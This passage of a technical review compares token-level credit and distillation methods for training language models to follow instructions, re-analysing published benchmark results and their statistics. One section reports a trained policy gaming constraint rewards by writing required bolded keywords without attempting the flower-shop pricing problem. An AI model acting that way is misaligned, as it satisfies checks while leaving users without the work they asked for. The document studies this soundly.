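Removing all the constraints at once needs only two teacher passes per response and gives about three quarters of the improvement over plain distillation. Testing each constraint alone does worse than plain distillation on MulDimIF (66.4% against 69.5%), especially on its hardest level (45.3% against 54.9%). All the variants used a weight of 2 and a clip of 5, which may favour the leave-one-out version because those values performed best in a sweep with leave-one-out prompts.

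The difference in average accuracy is surprisingly small, given that removing one constraint at a time and removing all at once gave shifts of opposite sign for 31.9% of tokens in 15,450 responses. Either most of these disagreements involve tiny shifts, or training works despite many errors in individual tokens.

Using only the largest shift at each token lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's overall MulDimIF accuracy from 72.9% to 71.0%, and using the two largest lowered it to 71.7%. The smaller shifts evidently carry useful information, even though a single constraint accounts for 42.6% of the total size of the shifts at a typical token, compared with 15.0% if all constraints contributed equally.

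### Results

Zheng and colleagues trained two students on HIR-16K. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, and Qwen3-4B had a teacher of its own size. In the last column, a frozen copy of the untrained student replaces each teacher.

| Student and test | Untrained | Plain distillation | CC-OPD | Teacher | CC-OPD, untrained copy as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of seven | 32.3 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 57.8 | 37.7 |
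| Qwen3-4B, average of seven | 59.4 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MulDimIF | 23.6 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MulDimIF | 56.9 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFBench | 15.3 | 22.8 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 32.5 | 36.3 |

CC-OPD beats plain distillation by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller student and 2.4 for the larger one. These averages are a little optimistic, because the researchers also used three of the seven benchmarks (IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF) to choose the weight and the clip. The average gains are 4.7 and 3.8 points on those three, and 3.1 and 1.4 on the other four, which use a judge model. The choice of settings isn't critical, though, since all 14 combinations the researchers tried with the smaller student beat plain distillation on all three tuning benchmarks.

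The small student also outscores its much larger teacher on MulDimIF, by 72.9% to 70.1% overall and by 59.4% to 53.1% on the hardest level. This is possible because CC-OPD trains the student to respond to constraints more strongly than the teacher does, whereas plain distillation trains it to copy the teacher. The target probability for each token is the teacher's probability multiplied by $e$ to the power of twice the clipped shift, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the bank example, this raises the target for "Call" from the teacher's 0.90 to above 0.9999.

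The teacher remains better on the other six benchmarks, and MulDimIF is the one that most resembles the training data. Another method, which amplifies the plain distillation reward, also beat the teacher on MulDimIF, with 70.3% to 71.3%.

CC-OPD needs no verifier during distillation, but its teachers were trained with verifiers. Zheng and colleagues trained them with GRPO on HIR-16K, using an all-or-nothing reward, with code checking the hard constraints and DeepSeek-V3.1 judging the rest. For Qwen3-4B, the teacher is the same model after GRPO, so the fair comparison is between the student's 64.3 and the teacher's 62.8, a gain of 1.5 points from adding a distillation stage.

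The untrained copy tests the leave-one-out signal more directly, because student and teacher start out identical. The plain distillation reward is therefore zero at first, and the shifts provide all the training signal. With this teacher, the average gain falls from 19.1 points to 5.4 for the smaller student and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the larger one, Qwen3-4B. Most of the improvement on MulDimIF disappears, so it evidently came from the teacher's earlier training. Qwen3-4B keeps nearly all of its gain on IFBench, which is encouraging because IFBench tests unfamiliar constraints, but the smaller student doesn't show the same pattern.

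The extra teacher passes make each training step take about 4.6 times as much computation for the smaller student. But CC-OPD matched plain distillation's best MulDimIF score in one-fifteenth as many steps, so it used about 30% of the computation overall. For Qwen3-4B, it used about 53%. Developers can reduce the computation per step by removing fewer constraints. Using only a tenth of the leave-one-out prompts, usually one per response, still raised the smaller student's IFEval accuracy from 70.7% to 75.1%, though it took twice as many training steps as the full version.

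### Giving the teacher a rubric that the student cannot see

A related group of methods adds information to the teacher's prompt instead of removing it. In *rubric-conditioned self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student with the rubric added to its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions from the question alone. This suits tasks such as medical advice, where the grader has a rubric that the request doesn't include.

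Rezaei and colleagues found that seeing the rubric raised a model's score by 31 to 46 points. Students distilled from a copy that saw the rubric improved by an average of 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with a judge. The medical training took about a million judge calls with GRPO and none with distillation. Gu and colleagues trained a model to write the rubrics, and their method averaged 70.6 on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 69.2 for GRPO.

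Other groups got worse results with rubric-conditioned self-distillation. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 60.1 after training with it, below both the untrained model (64.2) and GRPO (69.1). Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *RELAY* that the method scored below GRPO on all four tests in the training domains, and that its validation scores peaked within 185 steps and then declined. The findings may conflict partly because Rezaei and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, while Xia and colleagues report the result after 400 steps. This can't explain all of the conflict, because *RELAY* also tested models near their peak.

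Several methods therefore combine a teacher with rewards from a verifier. In *CriPO*, Xia and colleagues use the judge to find criteria that a response satisfies but that training would discourage because the response scores badly overall. The teacher then locates up to ten relevant tokens in each such response, and *CriPO* either cancels their penalty or gives them a small positive advantage. In a test on medical questions, the score was 61.4 without this correction, 61.6 with random tokens corrected, and 63.1 when the teacher chose the tokens, so nearly all of the benefit came from the choice of tokens. The full method also distils missing content from the teacher, and it beat GRPO by 2.9 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 3.3 with Qwen3-4B. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different grader, the gains were 3.1 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger.

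*RELAY* uses the teacher only for the first part of training. It adds distillation to GRPO and stops distilling when the student is no longer getting much closer to the teacher. In one test that started both runs from the same checkpoint, removing the teacher led to higher scores than keeping it.

*Using Experience Twice* keeps the teacher's influence small throughout. The policy compares eight attempts at a task and proposes four sets of criteria, and a verifier helps select the set that best tracks success. Each token's GRPO advantage changes by 0.01 times the difference between its log-probability with those criteria and without them. A difference of +5 adds 0.05 to the advantage, whereas in CC-OPD a shift of +5 adds 10 to the reward. The result of the task therefore usually determines the sign of the advantage, and a mistaken criterion can do little damage. On WebShop, a simulated shopping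 task, the success rate rose from 55.4% with GRPO to 63.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 66.2% to 77.1% for Qwen3-4B. Choosing one of the four sets at random gave 59.6% for the smaller model and 69.9% for the larger.

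## Whether token-level credit improves instruction following

RTT, CoRT and MRTPO all beat response-level training in the papers that introduced them. However, RTT and CoRT showed no clear advantage when researchers re-ran them for later papers, and nobody appears to have re-run MRTPO. The evidence best fits a gain of about one point from token-level credit, on top of the three to ten points that ordinary reinforcement learning provides.

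| Method | Result | Model | Token-level credit | All-or-nothing GRPO | Satisfaction-rate GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTT | First report | Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 59.4 | 59.3 | – |
| RTT | First report | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 53.3 | 51.1 | – |
| RTT | First report | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1 | 50.6 | 46.3 | – |
| RTT | Re-run | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 | – |
| RTT | Re-run | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7 | 37.5 | 41.7 | – |
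| CoRT | First report | Several | 4.4 above GRPO | – | – | – |
| CoRT | Re-run | Qwen3-4B | 60.8 | – | 61.1 | – |
| CoRT | Re-run | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | – | 56.5 | – |
| MRTPO | First report | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | – | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| MRTPO | First report | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | – | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Zheng and colleagues re-ran RTT for their CC-OPD paper, and Zhai and colleagues re-ran CoRT for their MRTPO paper. The scores are average accuracies in per cent. Each paper averages over a different set of measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first three rows use RTT with all-or-nothing reward.

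### RTT's first results

*Rubrics to Tokens* trained three models for 500 steps on HIR-16K, with eight responses per prompt. It used both response-level rewards, each with and without the token term. This table shows per-prompt accuracy, with each arrow going from the response-level baseline to RTT with the same reward.

| Model and reward | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
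| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 | 44.3 |
| All-or-nothing | 83.0 → 85.2 | 33.0 → 34.7 | 74.3 → 76.8 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Satisfaction rate | 84.3 → 85.0 | 32.3 → 34.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 46.0 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.7 | 25.9 | 51.1 | 29.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 79.7 → 82.3 | 32.0 → 32.3 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 32.1 → 32.5 |
| Satisfaction rate | 78.6 → 81.2 | 28.2 → 32.3 | 66.7 → 69.7 | 30.9 → 33.7 |
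| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 70.6 | 21.8 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 76.2 → 79.5 | 24.2 → 26.2 | 66.8 → 68.6 | 35.3 → 38.0 |
| Satisfaction rate | 68.2 → 74.5 | 23.8 → 25.5 | 56.9 → 66.3 | 36.3 → 37.6 |

RTT scored higher in all 24 comparisons. The paper reports average gains of 2.5 points per prompt and 1.6 per constraint over "the strongest RL baselines", but these figures average RTT's lead over the matching baseline for each reward, including one very weak baseline. With the satisfaction rate as its reward, ordinary GRPO left Llama below its untrained score on IFEval and ten points behind all-or-nothing reward on MulDimIF. All-or-nothing reward was the stronger baseline on average for all three models, and with that reward RTT's average gain was 1.8 points per prompt and 1.2 per constraint.

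Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. With all-or-nothing reward, it raised average per-prompt accuracy by 5.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 9.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 for Llama. RTT added another 1.7, 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning did much better than preference optimisation or fine-tuning on Gemini-3-Pro's responses, which changed the averages by −0.2 to +1.6 points.

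The scores may be noisier than the paper suggests. It describes each one as an average over five answers per prompt, but the 21 per-prompt IFBench scores in its main results probably come from one answer per prompt. All 21 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 294 (34.69%, for example, is 102 out of 294), and only about a fifth of five-answer averages would. If so, RTT's all-or-nothing gain on IFBench is five prompts for Qwen3-4B and one for Qwen2.5-7B.

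The consistency of the gains is better evidence than their size. The 24 comparisons come from six pairs of training runs, and RTT had the higher average in every pair. If token-level credit made no difference, RTT would lead in all six pairs about one time in 64, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Selection bias is a more serious concern. *Rubrics to Tokens* compared two normalisations, two sets of labels and several strengths for the token term on the same benchmarks it uses for its main results, and the published version of RTT uses the best-scoring option from each comparison. When scores vary by chance, the best of several options has usually benefited from luck, so its score overstates its quality. The score from a new run with the same settings does not have this bias.

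### The re-run of RTT

All nine people who wrote the CC-OPD paper had also worked on RTT. They re-ran RTT with its original implementation and hyperparameters, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the result. But the re-run isn't independent, and they were comparing RTT with a new method of their own.

The three benchmarks used for Qwen3-4B in both papers are IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF. All-or-nothing GRPO averaged 63.4% on them both times. RTT averaged 65.6% in its first report (65.1% with the satisfaction rate) and 63.5% in the re-run, so its lead shrank from 2.1 points to 0.1. In the re-run, RTT was ahead of all-or-nothing GRPO by 1.3 points on IFEval and 0.3 on MulDimIF, but behind by 1.2 on IFBench. On the four benchmarks that use a judge model, it was ahead by 0.1 points on one and behind by 0.3 to 2.0 on the others.

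The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B depends on which reward RTT used, and Zheng and colleagues do not specify it. Token-level credit added 0.2 points if the reward was all-or-nothing, but lowered the score by 4.0 points if it was the satisfaction rate. The all-or-nothing reward seems more likely because RTT's scores resemble those of the all-or-nothing baseline on most benchmarks.

In either case, the choice of reward mattered much more than the token term. Switching from all-or-nothing reward to the satisfaction rate raised the small model's average from 37.5% to 41.7%, with the largest gain on MulDimIF, from 36.0% to 49.0%. This is consistent with reward sparsity, which is worst for weak models. RTT reached only 38.8% on MulDimIF, closing little of that gap, even though its token term stays active when every response fails.

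Reinforcement learning also suited this model poorly. Fine-tuning it on a stronger model's responses scored 44.9%, higher than any of the three reinforcement-learning methods. The re-run on Qwen3-4B is therefore a better test of RTT.

### CoRT and its re-run

*CoRT* reports an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO with the same reward, across several models and instruction-following benchmarks. It describes the method as "competitive" with learned token-level methods such as RTT, which gained 2.5 points in a similar comparison. If the method performs only about as well as RTT, its larger gain probably reflects different benchmarks or weaker GRPO runs. One unstable baseline could contribute a lot to such an average, as Llama's did for RTT.

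Zhai and colleagues tested CoRT alongside their own method. They trained each model five times with each method and sampled five answers per test prompt. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. The last column averages the four measures shown and the per-constraint accuracies on IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF.

| Method | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average of seven |
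|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.8 | 31.0 | 56.5 | 38.2 | 58.3 |
| GRPO | 85.4 ± 0.2 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 62.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 0.3 |
| CoRT | 85.4 ± 0.5 | 34.7 ± 1.9 | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 38.9 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.8 |
| GDPO | 85.5 ± 0.5 | 36.4 ± 1.6 | 62.9 ± 2.8 | 38.9 ± 0.4 | 61.4 ± 0.8 |
| MRTPO | 85.7 ± 1.2 | 38.8 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 1.3 | 39.4 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 72.1 | 26.5 | 50.8 | 23.5 | 50.2 |
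| GRPO | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 35.9 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 0.8 | 26.0 ± 0.6 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
| CoRT | 81.3 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 1.6 | 55.1 ± 0.3 | 26.1 ± 0.8 | 56.4 ± 0.6 |
| GDPO | 81.9 ± 1.3 | 35.7 ± 2.6 | 55.3 ± 1.6 | 26.1 ± 0.9 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| MRTPO | 82.0 ± 0.8 | 38.9 ± 2.0 | 53.5 ± 1.7 | 26.2 ± 0.5 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |

In the re-run, CoRT averaged 0.3 points less than GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 less with Qwen2.5-7B. The 95% confidence intervals, based on variation between runs, are −1.2 to +0.7 and −1.0 to +0.7 respectively. This rules out a gain close to 4.4 points under these conditions, but it doesn't show that CoRT is harmful. Zhu and colleagues also found little benefit from CoRT on medical and scientific questions, where it averaged 60.7% against 60.3% for GRPO.

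### MRTPO against GDPO

MRTPO differs from GDPO only in how it distributes each constraint's advantage over the tokens, so GDPO is the right baseline. MRTPO's average was higher than GDPO's by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B (interval 0.2 to 2.1) and by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B (−0.3 to 1.7). Weighting the two models equally gives a gain of 0.9 points (0.3 to 1.6). This is the strongest evidence that token-level credit improves instruction following, although it comes from the team that designed MRTPO.

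The gain is concentrated on IFBench, where MRTPO was ahead by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B (interval 0.1 to 4.6) and 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B (−0.3 to 6.6). Both intervals are wide because IFBench scores vary a lot between runs. The combined gain for the two models is 2.8 points (0.9 to 4.7). Gains on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints are especially valuable. CC-OPD's largest gain over plain distillation with Qwen3-4B was also on IFBench.

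On IFEval and AdvancedIF, the per-prompt differences were at most half a point. On MulDimIF, MRTPO gained 2.5 points with Qwen3-4B but lost 1.8 with Qwen2.5-7B. Neither result is clearly different from zero, since the intervals are −1.0 to 6.0 and −4.2 to 0.6.

The seven-measure average gives IFBench extra weight because it includes both per-prompt and per-constraint accuracy for that benchmark. In a plain average of per-prompt accuracy on the four benchmarks, MRTPO gains 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the five measures not from IFBench fell slightly on average.

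Zhai and colleagues also argue that the gain grows with the number of rewards, as the theory of uniform credit would predict. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench after training with 5 to 13 constraints per prompt, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 points on database queries with three rewards. But IFBench is the instruction-following benchmark with the largest gains, while the database figures are averages over all the database benchmarks. The average instruction-following gains are only 1.2 and 0.7 points, which are smaller than the database gains. The three tasks also differ in many other ways, so the prediction still needs a test that changes only the number of constraints.

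### Does the placement of credit cause the gain?

Token-level methods change the size of updates as well as where the credit goes, and RTT also updates the model when all the responses in a group receive the same reward. Showing that where the credit goes matters requires controls that keep these other changes but put the credit on different tokens.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (RTT) compared four sources of token scores for Qwen3-4B, using an all-or-nothing reward. Simple labels came from a prompt that asked only for the text related to a constraint, and structured labels followed RTT's full rules.

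| Token scores | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| Classifier, simple labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 | 59.3 |
| Classifier, structured labels | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

The damage from random scores shows that badly placed credit can hurt, but not that well-placed credit helps. IFEval accuracy ended 13 points below the untrained model's, which is strange because random scores have no connection to the text, so their effects should cancel out on average and mainly slow learning. AdvancedIF accuracy ended two points above the untrained model's. Perhaps this run went wrong for another reason. The random and uniform runs also have identical IFBench scores both per prompt (32.99%) and per constraint (35.52%), which may be a coincidence or a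 copying error.

The comparison between labels is more useful because it shows that RTT's whole gain depends on the structured rules. With simple labels, RTT did no better on average than uniform credit. One plausible reason is that a model asked for related text tends to return some even when no particular words decided the verdict. The structured rules give every token the same label in those cases, which should switch off the token term. Careful labelling may therefore help as much by preventing misplaced credit as by finding the right words. But each row appears to come from one training run, so the 1.7-point difference could partly be chance.

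Randomly shuffling the weights within a response gives a cleaner test, because it changes their positions but not their values. Zhai and colleagues tried this with MRTPO on database queries, where scores vary less between runs. GDPO averaged 71.6%, MRTPO 73.2% and the shuffled version 71.0%. The shuffled version also has larger updates and uneven weights, so those alone can't explain the gain. The paper does not include the same test on instruction following, which would be more relevant here.

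A second control tests whether each reward needs its own weights. The policy replays the response with and without the information for all the rewards at once, and the combined advantage uses one shared set of weights. This control scored 72.6%, which keeps about 60% of the gain over GDPO.

Zhu and colleagues ran similar controls on medical and scientific questions. Their full method averaged 64.5%, a shared set of weights 61.7%, uniform credit 60.3% and shuffled weights 53.1%. With shuffled weights, the model scored below the 55.3% it had before training, probably because this method can give a few tokens very large weights, which do harm when they fall on the wrong tokens. The 11.4-point gap between the full and shuffled versions therefore overstates the benefit, since most of it is damage from misplaced weights. The real gain is the 4.2 points over uniform credit.

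In those experiments, the shared weights kept only a third of the gain. In about half of the responses, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the response's overall advantage. Reweighting the overall advantage cannot reward one part of such a response and penalise another.

CoRT has this limitation too, since it uses one set of weights for the whole rubric. Pooling may explain some of CoRT's weak results, but probably not all, because pooled weights still beat uniform credit in both of these experiments. CoRT also relies on the probability of the written token, which may have hurt its results, as it did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

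The controls support the view that where credit is placed is one cause of the gain on other tasks. Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion for instruction following. The controls do not show that the most relevant tokens should always get the most credit, since He, Wu and Wang found the opposite in mathematics.

### Does it speed up learning?

Uniform credit is right on average but noisy, so placing credit better should speed up learning even if the final score is the same. The clearest example comes from Zhai and colleagues, who trained models to call software tools and rewarded the correct output format separately from the correct call. After ten training steps, the smaller of their two models used the right format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO.

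That snapshot exaggerates the difference. On the training prompts, the median run reached a format reward of 0.8 after 13 steps with MRTPO, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. GDPO was only six steps behind MRTPO, but the test happened to fall just before it caught up. All three methods eventually learned the format, so MRTPO's advantage was that it learned faster.

In instruction-following training with Qwen3-4B, MRTPO passed the final IFBench score of every baseline at step 200 of 300. That is a third fewer steps, but each step takes 10% to 20% longer than a GDPO step, so MRTPO saved 20% to 27% of the computing time. This figure reflects final quality as well as speed, because a method that ends with a higher score will usually pass the baselines' final scores before it finishes training. IFBench scores also fluctuate, so the exact step at which MRTPO passed the baselines is uncertain.

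The learning curves in *Rubrics to Tokens* show RTT improving faster than ordinary GRPO on IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF. Both runs use the satisfaction rate, which was usually the weaker baseline. RTT needs 8.5% more GPU time for a full training run, so a modest speed-up would offset the extra time, though not the work of building the classifier. None of these comparisons varies the number of responses per prompt, so they don't show whether token-level credit can replace some of the sampling that uniform credit needs.

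### Why do the results disagree?

The papers differ in several ways that can change scores by more than token-level credit does.

RTT and CC-OPD were trained on all of HIR-16K, while Zhai and colleagues used a subset of 6,998 prompts whose constraints can all be checked by code. With that subset, ordinary GRPO scored 35.7% on IFBench for Qwen3-4B and 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the 34.7% and 32.3% first reported for RTT.

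The pattern reverses on MulDimIF, where GRPO scores 62.4% and 55.2% and RTT scores 76.8% and 71.8%. The subset probably leaves out the training prompts from MulDimIF. It has exactly as many prompts as one of the three categories that Zheng and colleagues list for HIR-16K, and a separate category contains 3,608 prompts with constraints in tables. If so, MulDimIF tests familiar constraints in the RTT paper and less familiar ones in the MRTPO paper, so a gain on it means something different in each paper.

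AdvancedIF scores depend heavily on the judge. The untrained Qwen3-4B satisfied every constraint on 44.3% of prompts with o3-mini as the judge, and on 38.2% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 29.5% and 23.5%. These six-point differences are more than twice as large as any gain from token-level credit on this benchmark. They don't affect comparisons within one paper, unless the judge gives higher scores to a style that one of the methods encourages.

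Differences in set-up make it risky to compare a new method with scores copied from another paper. The RTT, CC-OPD and MRTPO papers report slightly different scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B (for example, 56.1%, 56.9% and 56.5% on MulDimIF), which suggests that each team ran its own evaluation. Similarly, *CoRT*'s claim to be competitive with learned methods is informative only if those methods were trained and tested in the same set-up.

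**Choice of checkpoint.** Scores fluctuate late in training. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, its average on three benchmarks varied between 60.4% and 61.2% over the last 80 steps. Their final Qwen3-4B model scored below its best checkpoint by 0.6 points on IFEval, 0.3 on IFBench and 0.9 on MulDimIF. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last could create a gap of this size.

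Model size might explain the weakest result for RTT, which comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the first report on RTT covers models with 3 to 7 billion. It cannot explain the result of the re-run with Qwen3-4B, because the first report used the same model. It also can't explain the disagreement about CoRT unless CoRT works much better on models that Zhai and colleagues did not test.

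Training runs with different random seeds, which determine the order of prompts and the sampling of responses, can end at different scores. This could explain much of the disagreement about RTT on Qwen3-4B. The gain on the three shared benchmarks was 2.1 points in the first report and 0.1 in the re-run, and a true gain of one point would be consistent with both.

### How large an effect could these experiments detect?

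The five runs per method in the MRTPO paper make it possible to estimate how much scores vary by chance. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and each method has $n$ runs, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

$$2.8 \times s\sqrt{2/n}$$

at the usual 5% significance level. The factor 2.8 allows for the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real effect. The table applies this formula to the typical spread across both models and all four trained methods.

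| Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Detectable gain, one run each | Detectable gain, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, per prompt | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| IFBench, per prompt | 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| MulDimIF | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| AdvancedIF, per prompt | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Average of seven measures | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

By these approximate figures, an experiment with one run per method could reliably detect only gains of seven points or more on IFBench. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports no repeated training runs, and RTT's largest gain on that benchmark was 4.1 points. The paper's averages over three models are more trustworthy than any single score, because independent errors partly cancel. The re-run of RTT also reports no repeated runs and could easily miss a true gain of one or two points on Qwen3-4B, so it weakens the case for RTT but does not refute it.

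The MRTPO experiments are better designed, but their average gains of 1.2 and 0.7 points are close to the limit of what five runs can detect. Reliably detecting a one-point gain in the average score would take about six runs per method, and more than fifty on IFBench alone. More runs would not correct for the choice of settings, judge or training data. The most useful next experiment would therefore be for an independent team to train RTT, MRTPO and both response-level baselines on the same data, with the settings fixed in advance.

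## Effects on reasoning, answer quality and training stability

Training a policy to satisfy constraints also changes behaviour the constraints don't cover. When every token in a response gets the same credit, this training can make answers much worse while constraint scores rise. The papers on RTT, MRTPO and CC-OPD don't test whether token-level credit reduces or worsens this decline, and they provide little evidence about reasoning or training stability.

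### Reasoning and knowledge

*Rubrics to Tokens* tested its policies on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Each arrow goes from the untrained model to RTT with all-or-nothing reward.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.20 → 91.80 | 51.79 → 52.01 | 69.60 → 66.76 |
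| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.80 → 73.80 | 30.80 → 31.25 | 56.43 → 56.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.60 → 40.00 | 25.89 → 26.12 | 38.96 → 39.04 |

The three GPQA gains are probably one or two questions each, since the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 448, the size of the main question set. On MATH-500, the changes are +4.6, −1.0 and +3.4 points. If each score comes from one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points for Qwen3-4B and 3 for the other two models, so only the 4.6-point gain is clearly larger than chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, Qwen3-4B's loss of 2.8 points is about 340 questions. That is too many to be sampling error, though another training run might have given a different result.

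*Rubrics to Tokens* suggests that fine-grained credit keeps general reasoning from collapsing. The table can't support this because it includes no policy trained with only a response-level reward. Such policies already existed for the main experiments, so adding the comparison would have taken little extra work.

A model trained with uniform credit can also lose two or three points on a knowledge test, which suggests that token-level credit may have little to do with the changes. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on code-checked constraints with ordinary GRPO. Its score fell from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, and from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, it rose from 68.7 to 68.9.

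Formatting may also explain part of the mathematics gain. The MATH-500 prompt requires the final answer in a box, and a policy trained to follow such instructions could score higher without reasoning any better. Formatting can't explain all the results in the table, since the MMLU-Pro prompt also specifies a format for the last line and Qwen3-4B did worse on that benchmark. Comparing the number of answers the scoring program failed to read before and after training would show whether formatting contributed to the gain.

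### A training run that collapsed

The best evidence that RTT stabilises training comes from Llama-3.2-3B. With the satisfaction rate as the reward, ordinary GRPO became unstable partway through training. Accuracy on the training prompts dropped sharply, while the entropy of the policy's predictions, its distance from the reference model and the share of tokens that reached the clipping limit all rose quickly. None of these changes occurred when RTT was used with the same reward.

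*Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the collapse to reward ambiguity. This is plausible, but RTT keeps the ambiguous response-level advantage at full strength and only adds a token term, so at most it dilutes the ambiguity. All-or-nothing reward also gave good scores on this model without a token term, which makes it a simpler remedy. The comparison also seems to rest on one run per method. If, for example, one in three runs with these settings collapses, a single stable run of RTT is weak evidence that RTT prevents collapse.

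### Lower entropy: efficiency or lost variety?

RTT's policy had lower entropy than the satisfaction-rate baseline throughout training, and the gap widened. The paper takes this as a sign of more precise rewards. It could equally mean that the policy's responses had become less varied, and the average entropy of a response can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the bank example, raising the probability of "Call" from 0.5 to 0.99 at the end of the explanation lowers the policy's entropy there, which is what the user wants. If the same thing happens to the words of the explanation, every customer gets nearly the same text. This also hurts training, because GRPO needs responses that differ. RTT may also lower entropy further than it should, since its token term keeps raising the probability of required text that every response already contains. Measuring entropy separately inside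 and outside the required text would show which effect is larger.

Token-level credit can keep entropy higher, as Xia and colleagues found with *CriPO*, which removes or reverses the penalty on useful tokens in low-scoring responses. Entropy collapsed quickly under GRPO. Distilling missing content from a teacher slowed the fall, and adding the token correction kept entropy higher still through most of training. Penalising good phrasing for faults elsewhere in the response probably narrows the range of text the policy produces.

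### Shorter and longer responses

Responses can also get longer or shorter. When Zhai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write database queries, responses were 40% shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO, and average accuracy was slightly higher. Zhai and colleagues explain that MRTPO gives less of the reward for a correct result to any reasoning before the query that doesn't affect it.

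This explanation is incomplete. Less credit means smaller updates to the idle reasoning, whether they raise or lower its probability, and that alone should leave the reasoning in place. Whatever the cause, the shortening did no visible harm in a task where only the query matters. It could do harm in an explanation written for a customer, where the text that no verifier checks may be most of what the customer needs. The paper doesn't report response lengths for instruction following.

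*CriPO* produced longer responses than GRPO. On medical questions, the token correction clearly increased length beyond what distillation had added. Xia and colleagues argue that the extra text is relevant content, not padding, and cite higher rubric scores and an example. But rubric scores often rise when a response mentions more things, so they are poor evidence that the extra text isn't padding.

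### Constraints at the expense of the task

The clearest evidence of harm comes from training that gives every token the same credit. In the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, constraint training raised the Tulu 3 model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

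In an extreme example they give, the task was to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained policy repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and did not attempt the problem.

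Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed from the prompts. It rated the responses from before training higher. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a summary will be worse if each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is more worrying because that benchmark doesn't add such constraints to its requests.

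Their remedy was to add a second reward from a general preference model. If a response satisfied at least some constraints, a good preference score raised its total reward by 1 and a poor one lowered it by 0.5. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval dropped to 86.1 and IFBench to about 30. Under half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench remained, a larger loss than the paper's "slightly lower" suggests. This run also sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16, so the extra reward may not account for the whole drop.

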